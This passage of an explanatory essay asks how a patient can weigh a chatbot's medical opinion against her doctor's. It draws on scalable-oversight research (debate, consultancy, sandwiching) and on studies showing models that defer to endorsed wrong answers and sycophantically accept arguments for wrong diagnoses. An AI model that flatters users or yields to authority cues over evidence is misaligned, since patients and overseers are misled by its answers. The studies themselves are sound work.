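A patient alone with a chatbot hears its case at length while the doctor is absent. This is much more like consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser, than like debate. The chatbot can normally choose which answer to argue for, an arrangement researchers call open consultancy.

Even a chatbot that is usually right may often be wrong when it disagrees with a doctor. If the doctor and the chatbot are equally accurate, the chatbot is right in at most half of their disagreements. A consultant who is right half the time may therefore be a fair stand-in for a chatbot in these disagreements, unless the chatbot is clearly more accurate than the doctor.

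A chatbot that adopts the patient's suspicion resembles a consultant who argues for what the judge already believes. This happened by chance in 225 of the sessions that Rahman and colleagues ran on COVID-19 claims. Judges were right in 60% of those sessions beforehand and 61% afterwards. In the 90 sessions where the judge and the consultant were both wrong, 19% of judges switched to the right answer, compared with 75% when the consultant argued against a judge's wrong belief.

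Consultancy also raised confidence among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, by about 20 points compared with about 10 for debate.

### What the non-expert already knows

Researchers who study debate try to choose questions that the judge knows little about. But a patient knows things about herself that neither the doctor nor the chatbot knows, and an early experiment on supervising AI suggests that such knowledge can matter a lot.

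Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, based their experiment on sandwiching, in which the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use it and the experts who check the results. Their example is whether people without medical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. A patient alone with a chatbot attempts something similar, but no expert checks the results.

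The experiment used multiple-choice questions. Some came from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Others were about a story of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Participants could question a chatbot that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Questions about a story |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best accuracy of the chatbot alone | 66% | 67% |
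| Accuracy of people with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Average confidence of people alone | 54% | 38% |
| Average confidence of people with the chatbot | 80% | 75% |

People with the chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. They also became much more confident, but their confidence was not far above what their accuracy justified. On the exam questions, their average confidence went from 3 points below their accuracy to 5 points above it.

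These results come from only four people per task. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group who had done very well without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, feedback that patients rarely get, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the conversations and found that part of the gain may not have come from careful questioning. On the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the chatbot fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended up wrong (5.6). If careful questioning had exposed the chatbot's mistakes, one might expect them to have sent more. The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. Harder questions may also have taken longer to discuss, which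 would produce the same pattern. The pattern did not appear on the story questions.

This is discouraging for scalable oversight, because people will have less to add as AI models learn more. It is less discouraging for patients, because a chatbot can't know that a patient gets breathless when she lies down unless someone tells it, however much medicine it learns. She can sensibly rely on her own knowledge for facts about herself and on her advisers for medicine. But she still has to realize which facts matter, and people in the Oxford trial often left out important ones.

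### When the AI is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects where their knowledge would rarely help. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot running GPT-3.5, which had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. They knew it was usually but not always right. They also received tips based on what had worked for Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as asking about specific facts first.

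Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before they talked to the chatbot to 71% afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by copying the chatbot's original answers. When its original answer was wrong, they got the question right in only 72 of 192 cases.

Half the participants first read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each answer. This resembles a debate in which neither side replies, and a patient could get something close to it by asking a chatbot for the best case on both sides. Participants who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, those who had read the arguments were right significantly more often.

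Reading both arguments also made people trust the chatbot less. Because it was right three quarters of the time, they ended up worse calibrated than the others. But a chatbot that disagrees with a competent doctor may well be wrong more than a quarter of the time, in which case reading both arguments should help more. This is only an inference, and the researchers had not planned the analysis of the chatbot's wrong answers.

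In the second study, people had more time and could use the internet. The 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. The lists did not help, as people were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without.

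Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew surer of an answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. Joe Riley may have made the same mistake when he read the papers that his AI report cited. Even people who earned an extra $15 for each right answer became surer of GPT-4's wrong ones. A patient has far more at stake, so she may search for longer, but not necessarily in the right places.

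Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them outscored all 106 other participants, and two did worse than nearly all of those 106. The group is too small to prove much, but seeing an AI's answer first may hold back good researchers while helping weak ones.

### A chatbot that knows what the doctor thinks

Chatbots can defer to doctors just as people defer to chatbots. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added one line to exam questions saying which answer a particular person thought was right. Without that line, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of one set of medical questions right. When the line said a board-certified physician endorsed the right answer, the model got 92% right. When the physician endorsed a wrong answer, it got 19% right and became more confident in its mistakes. Wrong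 answers endorsed by a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

A patient would learn almost nothing if this model agreed with her doctor, because it would probably have agreed even if the doctor was wrong. All 11 models in the study were fairly small, though, and the researchers caution that the largest models may behave differently.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, found a similar effect when models had already made their own diagnosis. They tested seven models on 1,035 cases, suggesting a wrong diagnosis credited either to experienced clinicians or to neighbors with no medical training. Every model was less accurate after receiving the suggestion credited to clinicians, by 5 to 38 points. When they varied only the description of the source in a further test with GPT-5-mini, accuracy was 65% with clinicians and 72% with neighbors.

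Some stronger models are less swayed by a clinician's mistaken reasoning. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning left out the right diagnosis, the models' own lists included it 5.4 percentage points less often, on average, than when they saw no reasoning. The drop was 10 points for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, 2 to 4 points for GPT-5 with it, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

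A patient who disagrees with her doctor may tell the chatbot both the doctor's opinion and her own. The chatbot could then defer to the doctor or sycophantically agree with her. Either effect makes its answer less independent, and none of these experiments tested which is stronger.

### Bringing the two sides closer to a debate

Nobody in these experiments was deciding whether to challenge their own doctor. Still, the results suggest several things a patient could try, and researchers have tested some of them in other settings.

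She could ask the chatbot for its opinion before revealing what she or her doctor thinks. Lopez and colleagues recommend this to clinicians who use easily swayed models. The evidence for it comes from tests of AI models, not patients. Leaving out the doctor's diagnosis may not be enough, because the order of the facts can also steer a chatbot. When *CLIMB* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on cases with two equally severe conditions, the model identified the one whose symptoms were mentioned first about twice as often as the other.

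If the chatbot already knows the doctor's diagnosis, the patient could add that the diagnosis is uncertain. Lopez and colleagues tested a similar approach on three models, with the clinician expressing doubt about their own reasoning. The models recovered the accuracy they had lost to bad reasoning and still benefited from good reasoning. Nobody has shown that a patient's doubts about her doctor's reasoning work equally well.

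It is less certain that a patient benefits from writing down her own view before reading the chatbot's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. A patient who writes down her view first may similarly resist both good and bad advice, including her doctor's.

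Asking the chatbot for the best case on both sides is the approach tested most directly on people, in Recchia and colleagues' first study. The patient should probably not say which side more doctors favor. When Fang and colleagues told GPT-5-mini only the wrong diagnosis, it was right 59% of the time. Also mentioning the correct diagnosis raised accuracy to 83%, but adding that only one clinician in five favored the correct one lowered it to 62%. One of the two diagnoses was always right in that test. A patient can't count on that, so she should also ask what else could explain her symptoms.

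Hearing both sides can be unpleasant. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a few physicians said that conflicting suggestions from an AI confused them or made them uncomfortable. "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence," one wrote. Patients may find conflicting advice even harder to deal with, although some discomfort is appropriate when the evidence really is divided.

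A chatbot that argues both sides still doesn't know what the doctor saw or why he reached his conclusion. The patient gets closest to a real debate if she asks the doctor to respond to the chatbot's best objection and then gives his reply to the chatbot. One exchange may be enough, since Elasky and colleagues found that AI judges got most of the benefit of debate from the critic's first message. But nobody has tested whether patients who do this make better decisions.

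The chatbot's reaction to the doctor's reply can also be hard to interpret. Lopez and colleagues challenged models' diagnoses. When GPT-4o was wrong, it always accepted an argument for the right diagnosis, but when it was right, it still accepted an argument for a plausible wrong diagnosis 97% of the time. GPT-5, reasoning at length, accepted about 26% of the arguments for the right diagnosis and 6% of those for a wrong one.

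Suppose the doctor and the chatbot disagree, exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be. If the chatbot is GPT-4o and it gives in after hearing the doctor's argument, the chance that the doctor is right rises only from 50% to 51%. If GPT-5 gives in, the chance rises to about 81%. If GPT-5 keeps its answer, the chance falls to about 44%, which gives the patient little extra reason to overrule the doctor.

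A debate judge must choose between two answers, but a patient can ask her doctor whether a further test would show which diagnosis is right. If such a test exists and she can safely wait for the result, she doesn't have to decide who argued better.
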